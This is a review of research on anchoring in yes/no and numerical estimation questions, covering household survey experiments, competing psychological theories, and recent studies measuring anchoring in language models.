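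The result depends on where the questions start. In 1995, AHEAD interviewers asked about household spending in the past month, with a first threshold chosen at random. Hurd and colleagues estimated that median spending was $886 among people whose questions started at $500 and $1,455 among those whose questions started at $5,000. Random assignment makes it very unlikely that the second group spent so much more.

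Hurd and colleagues attribute the difference to anchoring. But the medians depend on all of a person's answers, and a partial pull towards the first threshold can change the later answers without changing the first. Researchers have to analyse the first answer separately to find out whether it is biased.

### House values in three wordings

Hurd's 1997 paper describes an experiment that varied both the first threshold and the wording. In 1996, interviewers for the Health and Retirement Study, a survey of Americans mostly in their fifties and sixties, asked homeowners in a sample of 7,387 people about the value of their homes. They started at $50,000, $100,000 or $150,000 and used one of three wordings, shown here for $100,000: "Would it be more than $100,000?", "Would it be $100,000 or more?" or "Would it be less than $100,000 or more than $100,000?" The third wording is balanced because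 it mentions both directions, so nobody can answer it by simply agreeing.

In each household, the person who knew most about its finances had stated the home's value earlier in the interview. They only had to compare the figure they remembered with the threshold, and the starting point made no consistent difference to their answers. The starting point did affect their spouses' answers. With the "or more" wording, about 50% of spouses put the home below $100,000 when the questions started at $50,000, compared with 38% when they started at $150,000.

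The "or more" wording reduced the share of answers below a given value by about six percentage points compared with the balanced wording, and "more than" reduced it by about two. Hurd gives no standard errors for these figures, but we would expect such reductions if some people tend to agree with the question. According to Van Soest and Hurd, a later analysis of the same experiment, Hurd's *Anchoring and Acquiescence Bias in Measuring Assets in Household Surveys* (1999), found many more "yes" answers with the two unbalanced wordings among the spouses, but hardly any difference among the people who handled the finances.

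Yes-saying can't explain everything, though. With the balanced wording, the spouses' median was about $90,000 when the questions started at $50,000 or $100,000, and about $100,000 when they started at $150,000. These medians also depend on the later answers, so they don't prove that the threshold changed anyone's first answer. Hurd could have checked the first answers against the values the other spouse had stated earlier, which would have served as a rough calibration group.

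### Monthly spending

Van Soest and Hurd used only the first answers from the AHEAD spending experiment. Interviewers asked a random part of the sample an open question about spending. About two thirds of this group gave an amount, and the others got a bracket question that started at $500, $1,000 or $2,000. The rest of the sample went straight to a bracket question that started at one of those thresholds or at $5,000. In all, 4,759 people gave a usable answer.

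It would be misleading to compare the stated amounts with the bracket answers, because people who decline to state an amount may spend more or less than those who do. Van Soest and Hurd avoid this problem by keeping everyone who got the open question together. Of those who stated an amount, 81.5% spent less than $2,000. Of those who didn't and whose bracket question started at $2,000, 75.1% said they spent less than that. Weighting these figures by the size of each group gives

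0.675 × 81.5% + 0.325 × 75.1% = 79.4%

Interviewers assigned the formats at random, so about 79.4% of the people who went straight to the $2,000 question should also have said they spent less, but only 70.1% did.

| Threshold | Below it, open question first | Below it, bracket question first | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $500 | 17.8% | 17.0% | 0.9 |
| $1,000 | 49.0% | 41.7% | 7.3 |
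| $2,000 | 79.4% | 70.1% | 9.3 |
| $5,000 | not available | 94.1% | – |

The true bias is probably larger than these gaps, because a third of the people in the first column also answered a bracket question. Refusals can't explain the gap at $2,000. Between 2% and 3% of each group gave no answer at all, and the gap would remain statistically significant even if all the nonrespondents in one group spent less than $2,000 and all those in the other spent more.

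The seven-point gap at $1,000 is especially informative because this threshold is close to the median, where random errors in the two directions should cancel out. The gap must therefore have a cause that favours "yes" or larger amounts.

Van Soest and Hurd then estimated how many people answered "yes" automatically and how often the others gave a wrong answer in either direction. The probability of yes-saying was 0.170 (standard error 0.037), and the probability of a wrong answer was 0.018 (standard error 0.039). Leaving wrong answers out of the model hardly changed its fit, but leaving out yes-saying made the fit much worse. Yes-saying also explains why the gap grows with the threshold, because few people should say "no" at $500 and so yes-saying can change few answers there. In the published 2008 version of the paper, van Soest and Hurd conclude that there is no evidence of anchoring in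 the first answer once they allow for yes-saying.

### Why automatic agreement is not the whole explanation

The answers at $5,000 contradict the estimate of 0.170. If 17% of people said "yes" automatically, at least 17% would have said "yes" to $5,000, but only 5.9% of the 778 people asked did. Van Soest and Hurd left this group out of their test because nobody who got the open question first had a bracket question starting at $5,000. The 5.9% also means careless wrong answers can't have been common at this threshold, since the correct answer for almost everyone was "no".

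In a companion paper, van Soest and Hurd give another reason to doubt that yes-saying is equally likely at every threshold. They divided the sample by income and looked at the $1,000 question. The gap between the formats was ten points among people with middle incomes, whose spending was probably near $1,000, and four points among the richest and poorest quarters combined.

When the companion paper fits a fuller model of spending with constant probabilities of error, the estimated probability of yes-saying falls to about 0.05 and that of a wrong answer to about 0.01. That model includes the people who started at $5,000, which probably explains most of the drop. A better-fitting version replaces automatic agreement with a leaning towards "yes" that varies from person to person. Someone who spends $900 might then say "yes" to $1,000 but not to $5,000. Allowing for random errors as well hardly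 improves the fit. Van Soest and Hurd conclude that anchoring plays only a minor role in the first question, but they warn that the two kinds of error are hard to separate using yes/no answers.

They use "anchoring" to mean errors in both directions. A threshold that raised some people's estimates of their spending from $900 to just over $1,000 would produce the same answers as yes-saying, as they define it. Every question in the experiment was worded "or more", so "yes" always meant the larger amount, and the data can't distinguish agreement with the question from a preference for larger figures. The house-value experiment suggests that agreement is at least part of the cause, since removing the chance to say "yes" lowered the reported values.

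Hearing the numbers may also have reminded people of expenses they had forgotten. Hurd and colleagues compared the AHEAD answers with data from a government survey that collects detailed spending by category. Average monthly spending among households headed by someone aged 70 or over was $1,738 in the government survey, but people who answered AHEAD's open question reported only $1,252. If a bracket question makes some people think harder about their spending, it could produce more "yes" answers and make those answers more accurate.

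It isn't clear who is most prone to yes-saying. In a model with constant probabilities, van Soest and Hurd estimate a yes-saying rate of 0.147 for the people who handled their household's finances and 0.311 for the rest. This fits the idea that uncertain people agree more, but the second figure has a standard error of 0.095, and the better-fitting model in the companion paper reverses the difference.

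### Asking the question the other way round

Reversing the wording is a more direct test of yes-saying. In their second study, Grau and Bohner asked some students whether the Elbe was longer than 543 km and others whether it was shorter. Anyone who should say "yes" to one wording should say "no" to the other, apart from the few who think the river is exactly 543 km long. Without yes-saying, the answers to the two wordings combined should split about evenly between "yes" and "no", wherever the threshold is.

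The answers were split almost evenly, with 48.82% "yes", 49.96% "no" and the rest missing. If 17% of the answers had been automatic agreement, about 58% would have been "yes". Yet a third of the answers at the more distant thresholds were extreme, while Grau and Bohner expected 16%. Automatic agreement could produce that many extreme answers only if it accounted for half of all answers, and then three quarters would have been "yes".

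The even split also counts against the theory that people look mainly for evidence that the statement in the question is true, which should produce extra "yes" answers to both wordings. A preference for "longer" would also have to determine an implausibly large share of answers, about half, to produce so many extreme ones. More likely, students made mistakes in both directions or the threshold pulled some of their estimates past it.

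These results don't necessarily conflict with those from AHEAD. Grau and Bohner's students filled in a general knowledge questionnaire, while most AHEAD respondents were over 70 and were talking to an interviewer on the telephone about their own money. People may say yes more readily to an interviewer than on a paper questionnaire. But not every yes/no question about money produces a bias. Van Soest and Hurd mention an experiment by Frykblom and Shogren in which yes/no and open questions gave similar results for what students would pay for a book.

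### Balancing the answers

People who choose between two responses many times tend to use both about equally often. Tam argues that this habit, which I'll call response balancing, could explain the excess of extreme answers without any change of opinion. If a questionnaire has mostly high thresholds, the right answer is usually "less". Students who notice that they keep choosing "less" may choose "greater" when they are unsure.

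Tam tested this with the ten target questions, which always had median thresholds. Students said "greater" to 55.3% of them when the other 28 questions, the fillers, had low thresholds and to 69.1% when the fillers had high ones. The difference went in the same direction for all ten targets. If the students had simply learned from the high fillers that thresholds were usually too high, they would have said "greater" to the targets less often than with low fillers.

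The experiment also gives a rough idea of how much balancing could explain. The fillers moved answers to the target questions by about seven points either side of the midpoint between the two conditions. Extreme answers to the fillers were about eight points too common, averaged over high and low thresholds. If balancing moved the filler answers as much as the target answers, it would explain nearly all of this excess. But fewer people are undecided about a threshold at the 90th percentile than about one at the median. If estimates follow a normal curve, balancing that moves answers by seven points at the median would move them by only about four at the 90th percentile, which is half of the excess.

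Response balancing doesn't explain Grau and Bohner's results. Each of their students saw about as many high thresholds as low ones, so unbiased answers would already have been split about evenly between yes and no.

Balancing also doesn't explain why students in Tam's control condition, where all 38 thresholds were medians, answered "greater" for 63.5% of the targets. Tam suggests that people favour the option that conventionally comes first, and that English speakers use words like "greater" more readily than words like "less". Screen position can't be the cause, because Tam showed "less" first to half of the students.

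The 63.5% rate for the ten target questions may also exaggerate the general preference for "greater". In the same condition, people answered "greater" to the filler questions only 55.5% of the time, which makes the average for all 38 questions about 58%. The targets were deliberately obscure, so the preference may be stronger when people are less sure. The difference may also be an accident of the ten questions and their estimated medians.

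The eight-point excess among Tam's students, who had no "yes" to choose, is close to the seven-point gap at AHEAD's $1,000 threshold. Some of what van Soest and Hurd call yes-saying may therefore be a preference for the larger quantity, but it can't all be, because the wording changed the answers in Hurd's house-value experiment.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

None of these experiments controlled for all the explanations at once. A better one would ask each person a single question, which leaves nothing to balance. It would randomly assign the wording ("longer" or "shorter") and set the threshold at the 5th, 50th or 95th percentile of a large calibration group's estimates. Let L be the share of people who say "yes" to "Is it longer?" and S the share who say "yes" to "Is it shorter?" at the same threshold. Without yes-saying, L and S should add up to 1, so

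yes-saying = L + S − 1

Comparing this figure across the three thresholds would show whether people agree at a constant rate or mainly when the threshold is close to their own estimate.

The average share who place the quantity above the threshold is

M = (L + 1 − S) / 2

At the median, M should be 50%. Automatic "yes" answers cancel out because they place the quantity above the threshold in one wording and below it in the other, and careless mistakes cancel out too. If M is above 50% at the median, people prefer the larger quantity. At the other two thresholds, M would show whether there are too many extreme answers in both directions. The experimenter would have to allow for automatic agreement there, because it moves M towards 50%. For example, if 14% of people always said "yes", M at the 95th percentile would be about 11% instead of 5%.

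The experiment would need about 1,600 people for each wording to have an 80% chance of detecting five points of yes-saying at the median. With three thresholds, that comes to more than 9,000 people, about twice as many as in the AHEAD experiment, not counting the calibration group. Asking each person several questions would reduce the number of people needed, provided everyone saw an even mixture of high and low thresholds.

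Any remaining excess of extreme answers could come from careless mistakes or from a real change of opinion. To separate the two, the experimenter could add a group that sees the same thresholds but gives only an estimate.

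## How the threshold carries over to a later numerical estimate

In the usual two-step procedure, the yes/no question can greatly shift the estimate that follows. When Jacowitz and Kahneman asked about the length of the Mississippi, their calibration group gave a median of 800 miles. People who first compared the river's length with a low threshold gave a median of 300 miles, and those who compared it with a high one gave a median of 1,500.

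### The size of the effect

Schley and Weingarten's *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* is the largest meta-analysis of such experiments. Across 1,280 comparisons, people given a high anchor made estimates that were on average 0.825 standard deviations higher than those of people given a low anchor (95% confidence interval 0.765 to 0.884). If estimates follow a normal curve, a randomly chosen person from the high-anchor group gives a larger number than a randomly chosen person from the low-anchor group about 72% of the time. The effect remains large after corrections for publication bias.

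The average is a poor guide to any particular question, though. Sampling error accounts for only about 6% of the variation between results. The rest comes from differences between the experiments, such as how far apart the anchors were and how much people knew.

The effect of the two-step procedure replicates well. In the first Many Labs project, published in 2014, Klein and colleagues put four of Jacowitz and Kahneman's questions to about 5,000 people around the world and found the effect again. The gaps between the raw estimates were smaller than in the original experiment but still substantial.

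Results are much less dependable when people see a number without having to compare it with anything. Critcher and Gilovich reported in 2008 that a number on an athlete's shirt could affect a judgment about the athlete. A larger replication of one of their studies found no effect, and Replication Index's *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust* concludes that the effect of such incidental numbers isn't real. David Shanks and colleagues reached the same conclusion in 2020 from a meta-analysis and new experiments. Schley and Weingarten also find that incidental numbers have a smaller effect or none.

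The evidence for anchoring of prices is mixed. *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) reviewed 53 studies of how much people would pay for something or accept in exchange for it. The early studies found strong and consistent anchoring, but later ones found weaker and less consistent effects. *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* (Maniadis, Tufano and List, 2013) presented new evidence that casts doubt on some of the early results.

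### Estimates sorted by the answer before them

Grau and Bohner compared each estimate with the yes/no answer that came before it. In their first study, 97.25% of the estimates agreed with the answer, and three of 2,650 equalled the threshold. In the second study, 89.54% agreed and 3.28% equalled the threshold. An estimate of exactly 543 km, for example, is consistent with answering "no" to "Is the Elbe longer than 543 km?"

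Grau and Bohner then separated the estimates that followed extreme answers (above a high threshold or below a low one) from those that followed expected answers. In the first study, after extreme answers, estimates for high thresholds were 2.09 standard deviations above those for low thresholds. After expected answers, the gap was only 0.05, which was not significant. In the second study, the gaps were 1.76 and 0.18. They conclude that people recall facts that support their answer, and that the anchoring effect comes from people who give extreme answers.

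But the same pattern could appear even if the threshold had no effect. Someone who has always believed that the Elbe is 800 km long will say it is longer than 543 km and then write down 800. The extreme answers after a high threshold therefore come mostly from people with high estimates, and those after a low threshold from people with low estimates. Agreement between the answer and the estimate also doesn't show that the answer influenced the estimate, because the two will always agree when people report the same opinion twice.

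We can work out how large a gap sorting alone would produce. If estimates follow a standard normal curve, the average of those above a threshold a is

φ(a) / (1 − Φ(a))

where φ(a) is the height of the curve at a. For a threshold one standard deviation above the mean, this gives 1.53. The estimates below that threshold average −0.29. A low threshold gives the same figures with the signs reversed. The table compares the resulting gaps with those in Grau and Bohner's first study.

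| Answer before the estimate | Distance of threshold from mean | Gap from sorting alone | Observed gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extreme | 0.5 SD | 2.28 | 1.64 |
| Extreme | 1 SD | 3.05 | 2.58 |
| Expected | 0.5 SD | −1.02 | −0.26 |
| Expected | 1 SD | −0.58 | 0.39 |
| All answers | 0.5 SD | 0 | 0.45 |
| All answers | 1 SD | 0 | 0.98 |

Sorting alone can explain why the gap is so much larger after extreme answers, but it can't explain a difference between the two groups' overall averages. Random assignment would make those averages equal if the thresholds had no effect. The observed figures in the last two rows, which are weighted by how often students gave each type of answer, show an effect of about half the distance between the thresholds.

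The overall effect Grau and Bohner report doesn't establish this. It gives the two types of answer equal weight, although only about a third of the answers were extreme. With equal weights, sorting alone would produce gaps of 0.63 and 1.24, not far below the published 0.69 and 1.49.

The table also suggests that the threshold affected people who gave the expected answer. Sorting people by their answers removes the high estimates from this group after a high threshold and the low estimates after a low one. Sorting alone must therefore make the group's average estimate lower after a high threshold than after a low one, whatever the shape of the distribution. At one standard deviation, it was instead 0.39 higher. Grau and Bohner found an average gap near zero in this group, probably because sorting happened to cancel out a pull towards the threshold.

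### When the experimenter supplies the answer

Experimenters can't randomly assign people's own answers, but they can tell everyone the right answer. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, gave 180 people true hints about river lengths. Each hint was either that the river was longer than about half its real length or that it was shorter than twice its real length.

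Estimates of river length averaged 1,567 km more after the high numbers than after the low ones. People who used the hints only to rule out impossible lengths would show the opposite pattern, because "longer than" rules out short rivers and "shorter than" rules out long ones. The hints gave the correct direction, so the effect doesn't depend on people choosing the wrong one. Participants in the Many Labs experiment were also told which side of the number the truth was on, and the results support the same conclusion.

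The pattern reversed when Röseler and colleagues had 290 people mark the distance between two cities on a line that ran from 0 to 1,300 km. For cities 411 km apart, the average estimate was about 626 km after a low hint and 442 km after a high hint. The researchers interpret this as people moving too far away from the anchor. A simpler explanation is that people used the hints to rule out part of the line. A hint that the distance is more than a low number rules out only a small part of the line, and the middle of the rest is well above 411 km.

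### Stopping too soon

Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people start from the anchor and adjust too little. In later versions of this theory, people stop at the first value that seems plausible. Someone who thinks the Elbe could be anything from 200 to 500 km long would adjust down from an anchor of 543 km and stop near 500 km, which would leave the yes/no answer unchanged.

If the theory is right, the effect should be larger when people consider a wider range of values plausible. Chapman and Johnson describe an experiment by Quattrone and colleagues that found this. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people, also supports the theory. Anchoring was stronger when participants had a second mental task, which would leave less capacity for adjusting. It was also stronger with more extreme anchors.

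Plausible anchors also affect estimates, which is hard to explain by adjustment. In *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*, Strack and Mussweiler cite an experiment by Northcraft and Neale on a house with a listing price of $74,900. Prices between $65,900 and $83,900 affected people's valuations, although all of them were believable and gave people no reason to adjust.

Time pressure is another difficulty for the idea that people adjust from the anchor, because people with less time should adjust less and stay closer to it. Röseler and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 898 people in total. In one, 368 people estimated quantities such as the top speed of a house cat after seeing another participant's supposed answer. A time limit cut their average response time from 9.9 to 4.2 seconds but did not significantly increase the anchoring effect. Across all four experiments, the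 correlation between time pressure and the strength of anchoring was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.045 to 0.086.

Röseler and colleagues conclude that the current version of the theory is wrong. Their evidence is weaker than the total of 898 people suggests, because two of the experiments did not find the usual anchoring effect. One of these, on city distances, found the reverse effect. In the other, 60 people saw a block of letters for two seconds and chose between a correct and an incorrect count of the "b"s in it. When there was a hint, the incorrect count was closer to it.

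The hint had no significant effect on these choices overall, and its interaction with time pressure was not significant either. But the published coefficients imply that, under time pressure, people chose correctly about 64% of the time without a hint and 55% with one, compared with 59% and 57% without time pressure. A rough calculation from the standard errors suggests that chance is unlikely to explain the nine-point difference under time pressure. This comparison was not the planned test, so it needs repeating, but the difference is in the direction the adjustment theory predicts.

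### Recalling facts that fit the threshold

Strack and Mussweiler propose a theory called selective accessibility, in which people answer the yes/no question by considering whether the quantity might equal the threshold. They search their memory for facts that fit that possibility, and these facts are still on their minds when they make the estimate.

In their first experiment, 32 students judged whether a dimension of the Brandenburg Gate or Cologne Cathedral was above or below a threshold. Some then estimated the same dimension and others a different one. For example, a student might compare the gate's height with 150 metres and then estimate its width. High thresholds raised estimates by 1.75 standard deviations when the dimension stayed the same, but by only 0.24 when it changed. We would expect this if people had recalled facts about height that were of little use for judging width.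 However, each condition had only eight students.

In another experiment, they measured the response times of 67 students. If the timings are natural logarithms of milliseconds, students took about 7.2 seconds to compare a quantity with a plausible threshold and 6.5 seconds with an absurd one. They then took about 4.4 seconds to estimate the quantity after a plausible threshold and 6.6 seconds after an absurd one. Strack and Mussweiler argue that plausible thresholds make people think about the object itself, which leaves them less to work out when they make the estimate. People can tell that the Elbe is shorter than 45,000 km without thinking about that river in particular. Yet the absurd thresholds shifted estimates at least as much as the plausible ones, so recalling relevant facts can't be the only cause of anchoring.

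The most direct evidence for the selective accessibility theory has not replicated. Mussweiler and Strack reported in *The use of category and exemplar knowledge* that people who had compared the average price of a car with a high figure were quicker to recognise the names of expensive makes. Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019) repeated the test in four experiments and tried a different method in a fifth, which they reported in *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*. None of the five experiments supported the theory.

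Some other results do fit selective accessibility. Bahník and Strack (2016), in *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect*, reasoned that the yes/no question should make no difference if the open question already brings the same facts to mind, and they found cases where the anchoring effect disappeared. But Röseler and colleagues cite later work by Bahník as evidence against the theory. The results in *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* also fit selective accessibility less well than they fit adjustment or random noise in people's judgments.

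### Exposure to a number

Perhaps a number only has to be on people's minds to affect their estimates. Chapman and Johnson describe experiments by Wilson and colleagues (1996) in which people did calculations with large numbers and then estimated the incidence of cancer. Five pages of calculations raised the estimates, but one page didn't. In another experiment, people compared a number with the count of physicians and surgeons in a phone book and then estimated how many countries belong to the United Nations. The number affected estimates nearly as much as it did when people compared it with the count of countries.

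These results are hard to reconcile with the Brandenburg Gate experiment, where changing the dimension removed most of the effect. The meta-analysis is more consistent with the gate experiment, as it shows a reduced effect or no effect when the anchor concerns a different dimension. Exposure therefore seems too weak to explain the large effects of the two-step procedure, although it may contribute to them.

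### Saving mental effort

Falk Lieder and colleagues argued in 2018 that stopping too soon can be a rational use of limited time. If a person starts at the anchor and each step of thinking removes a fifth of the remaining distance to their best possible estimate, then 0.8ⁿ of the original distance remains after n steps, or 33% after five. A sixth step would remove only 7% of the original distance, so it may not be worth the effort.

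In the model of Lieder and colleagues, the steps are partly random, so some searches that start at the threshold will stop on the wrong side of it. This gives the model an advantage over steady adjustment in one direction, because it could produce the excess of extreme yes/no answers as well as the shift in later estimates.

Lieder and colleagues also found that people relied more on anchors when taking longer was penalized more heavily, as the model predicts. Röseler and colleagues doubt whether this was the usual anchoring effect, because the task was so different from standard ones. If people save effort rationally, they should also think longer when they are paid for accuracy, but the evidence on that is mixed. Chapman and Johnson list three studies in which payment didn't reduce anchoring and one in which it did slightly, while Schley and Weingarten find smaller anchoring effects in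 studies with incentives. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* assigned incentives at random and found that they made little or no difference.

### A change in how people use the scale

Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon argued in 2012 that anchors change how people use numbers without changing what they believe about the object. In one of their experiments, people who had first estimated a raccoon's weight gave a lower figure for a giraffe's. On their account, after people think about a raccoon's weight, a thousand pounds seems like more, so a smaller figure seems enough for a giraffe. Frederick and Mochon found that the effect didn't extend to related judgments on other scales.

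This theory can explain why a threshold in dollars affects estimates in dollars but not in percentages. It doesn't explain the Brandenburg Gate result as well, because if a threshold of 150 metres changes how people use metres, it should affect their estimates of the gate's width about as much as their estimates of its height.

The theory matters for decisions, because a change only in the reported number shouldn't affect what people do. Brewer, Chapman and colleagues (2007) tested this in the pulmonary embolism experiment of *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices*, with 191 family doctors in Iowa. The doctors read about a 32-year-old woman with chest pain and a cough, and said whether her chance of an embolism was more or less than a threshold of either 1% or 90%. They then estimated the chance and chose what to do next. The average estimate was 23% after the low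 threshold and 53% after the high one. These estimates are probabilities of an embolism, not of some quantity exceeding a threshold.

The doctors' treatment choices did not vary with the threshold. Brewer and colleagues scored each doctor from 1 for waiting to 3 for medication or hospital, and the correlation between this score and the threshold was −0.01. Although 112 of the 174 doctors in the analysis got the middle score, for ordering tests, the scale was fine enough to show that doctors who gave higher estimates chose more aggressive treatment, with a correlation of 0.33. If that link were causal, the threshold's correlation of 0.51 with the estimates should have produced a correlation of about 0.51 × 0.33 = 0.17 with treatment. The 95% confidence interval for the observed correlation runs from about −0.16 to 0.14, so the experiment gives some evidence against an effect of that size.

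A parallel experiment with HIV-positive patients is less informative. The patients estimated the chance that a partner would become infected after a condom broke, averaging 43% after a threshold of 1% and 64% after a threshold of 90%. Their recommendations didn't differ significantly either, but the same calculation predicts a correlation of only 0.10, which is too small to detect reliably with 81 people.

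Brewer and colleagues favour an explanation based partly on scale distortion. A doctor who says 53% after considering 90% may be no more worried than one who says 23% after considering 1%. This would also explain why, among doctors who gave the same estimate, those with the low threshold chose more aggressive treatment. However, the link between estimates and treatment may not be causal. Doctors who worry a lot may give high estimates and also treat aggressively, in which case moving the estimate alone would not change their treatment. Under either explanation, a 30-percentage-point shift in a stated probability doesn't prove that decisions have changed.

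### Random numbers and chosen numbers

Moving towards a threshold that someone chose for a reason can make an estimate more accurate. Suppose the person who thinks the Elbe is 400 km long moves 36% of the way towards any threshold. The river is actually about 1,090 km long, so any threshold between 400 km and about 4,200 km would improve the estimate, while one below 400 km would make it worse. People who learn from experience that the numbers in questions tend to be informative have good reason to move towards them.

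A sensible person should still ignore a number that is known to be random. In a 2003 experiment, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec asked students whether they would buy products such as wine at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The digits had a large effect on the highest price the students were then willing to pay. Bergman and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same kind of number and got similar results. Two other teams rolled dice in front of participants, which made the randomness obvious, and found no effect. But their participants were selling instead of buying, so the dice may not explain the difference.

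Larger datasets also suggest that people discount uninformative numbers. Schley and Weingarten find reduced or null effects for random numbers, and *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* finds smaller effects for anchors that were less informative about the true value. Part of the usual anchoring effect therefore probably comes from people reasonably treating the number as a hint about the true value.

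Other evidence shows this can't be the whole explanation. Strack and Mussweiler told their participants that the thresholds were random, and some were too absurd to be hints, such as a length of 45,000 km for the Elbe. Estimates were still 0.42 standard deviations higher after absurdly high thresholds than after absurdly low ones. Chapman and Johnson also found anchoring among people who said the anchor was uninformative. People who considered it informative showed a larger effect than the others in one experiment, but a smaller effect in another. People's comments about a threshold are therefore a poor guide to how much it has influenced them.

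## How far a threshold moves a language model's numerical estimate

Anchoring experiments are in one way easier to run on language models than on people, because a model starts every conversation afresh. An experimenter can give the same model a high threshold, a low one and none at all, instead of finding a separate group of people for each.

Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, closely followed the two-step procedure. They asked, for example, how many fjords there are in Norway and whether the number is higher or lower than 2,500. The model had to reply with only "Higher" or "Lower". They then asked for a number, repeating the question without the threshold. The first question and its answer remained in the conversation, so both could influence the estimate. Replies vary from run to run because the software picks tokens at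 random according to their probabilities, so they ran each version 100 times and calculated the anchoring index from the medians.

The SynAnchors dataset has 60 questions with thresholds and 40 with incidental numbers instead. In one of the 40, the sentence "The slot machine stopped on 114" comes before a question about the weight of a pelican, and the model doesn't have to compare the weight with 114.

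*Anchors in the Machine* uses token probabilities instead of repeated runs. It takes the probability of every answer from "0%" to "100%", rescales them to add up to 1, and calculates the average answer. The average can reveal a shift too small to change the most likely answer, but it ignores anything else the model might have written.

With thresholds of 10 and 65, the median shift across six models was 7.17 percentage points. Dividing that shift by the 55-point difference between the thresholds gives an anchoring index of 0.13, compared with 0.36 in Tversky and Kahneman's wheel-of-fortune experiment. The lower index doesn't show that models are less prone to anchoring than people, because the questions differed and the models were small and old, ranging from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B.

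The experimenter also needs a control prompt. If it contains only the open question, the anchored prompt has an extra sentence, which can itself change the model's probabilities. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, kept the slot-machine sentence in the control prompt and replaced the number with a string of Xs that took up the same number of tokens, so any remaining difference must come from the number.

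### Memorised experiments and memorised facts

A model's training data may have included the wheel-of-fortune experiment, so the model could give a higher estimate after 65 than after 10 simply because the participants in that experiment did. *Anchors in the Machine* therefore leaves the question about African countries out of its totals. It asks about other groups of countries and varies the thresholds, from 15 and 70 to 35 and 90.

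Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested whether recognising the experiment affects anchoring in gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Some prompts labelled the task a study of anchoring, and others presented it as routine estimation. On questions about invented quantities, the median index was 1.01 with the label and 0.95 without it. The label had a far greater effect in a conformity experiment, where it raised the share of replies that followed a wrong majority from 0% to 83%. Recognising the experiment therefore doesn't seem to be the main cause of anchoring in this model, although the model might recognise a familiar design without a label.

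A model may also have memorised the answer. Huang and colleagues tried to select questions that models couldn't already answer. This makes anchoring easier to detect, but their results may overstate how often it happens with ordinary factual questions.

Such a selection also goes out of date. Jhang combined 36 of their questions with 24 new ones and used ten of the 60 to check whether the models could already give the correct answers. GPT-6.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash answered too many correctly, so Jhang dropped the planned significance tests of anchoring for both.

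### Thresholds and incidental numbers

Huang and colleagues tested 11 models. They counted a threshold question as showing anchoring if the estimates after the high and low thresholds differed significantly and the index was above 0.4. For an incidental number, the estimates made with it had to differ significantly from those made without it, and by more than 20% on average. The table gives the results for seven of the models.

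| Model | Average index, thresholds | Questions showing anchoring, thresholds | Questions showing anchoring, incidental numbers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.62 | 48% | 68% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.61 | 63% | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.39 | 38% | 29% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.48 | 48% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 37% | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking mode | 0.32 | 33% | 5% |
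| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.28 | 32% | 15% |

Huang and colleagues put the index for people at about 0.4 to 0.6, and conclude that most of the models anchor at least that strongly. Six of the 11 models had an average index above 0.4, but none of the three largest did. The averages are also somewhat too high, because they ignore the sign of each index. If a model's estimates moved towards the threshold on one question (an index of 0.5) and away from it on another (−0.5), the average would be 0.5 instead of zero.

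In the larger models, thresholds affected estimates on more questions than incidental numbers did, which resembles the pattern in people. Three of the smaller models showed the opposite. The comparison is rough because the two sets of questions differed, as did the criteria for counting an effect. The criterion for incidental numbers didn't require estimates to move towards the number.

AnchorBench, a 2026 benchmark by Borjigin and colleagues, separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones and varies how the prompt presents the number, according to Jhang.

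### How much depends on the experimenter's choices

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, measured how far the index changes with the design of the experiment. The designs covered every combination of nine models, three general instructions to the model, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the number, five questions and two rules for outliers:

9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430 specifications

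The index ranged from below 0 to above 1. A researcher could therefore choose specifications to report that models anchor as people do, that they don't anchor at all, or that their estimates move away from the threshold. Trying another prompt takes seconds and costs almost nothing, and readers may never learn about the prompts that the researcher tried and dropped.

Some of this range is probably noise. Each specification uses only one question, and the index divides the difference between two medians by the gap between the anchors. If the medians differ by 5 by chance, the index is 0.1 when the anchors are 50 apart but 0.5 when they are 10 apart. We should therefore expect a few extreme values among 2,430, even if most designs give similar results.

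Vaccaro presented the number in a comparison question, embedded it in the text, or mentioned it incidentally, but did not report a separate average for each method. The results vary widely, and without those averages readers can't tell how much of the variation comes from the comparison question.

Even for a single model, the index can differ greatly between experiments. GPT-4o averaged 0.34 on the SynAnchors threshold questions but 0.13 in a pricing scenario in *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* (2025). GPT-4.5 scored 0.06 in the same scenario. The other three models each gave the same price in every run, so their index was zero. Repeating a prompt 20 times adds little information about models this consistent, and asking 20 different questions would add more.

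### Known facts and invented quantities

The model's prior knowledge of the quantity makes an even larger difference. Bose gave gpt-oss-120B general knowledge questions and similar questions about invented things, such as commodities that don't exist. On the general knowledge questions, the median index was 0.000 in all six versions of the prompt, which varied the label and the personality the model was told to adopt. On the invented quantities, it was between 0.90 and 1.01, so the model more or less repeated the anchor. Bose gives 0.49 as the figure for people.

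The median could be zero even if some questions showed anchoring. Each version produced about 160 usable replies from 20 runs, which suggests only eight questions, and three of those could have shown a large effect without moving the median. However, Jhang found a mean index of only 0.039 for the same model on other factual questions, so any effect on known facts is probably small.

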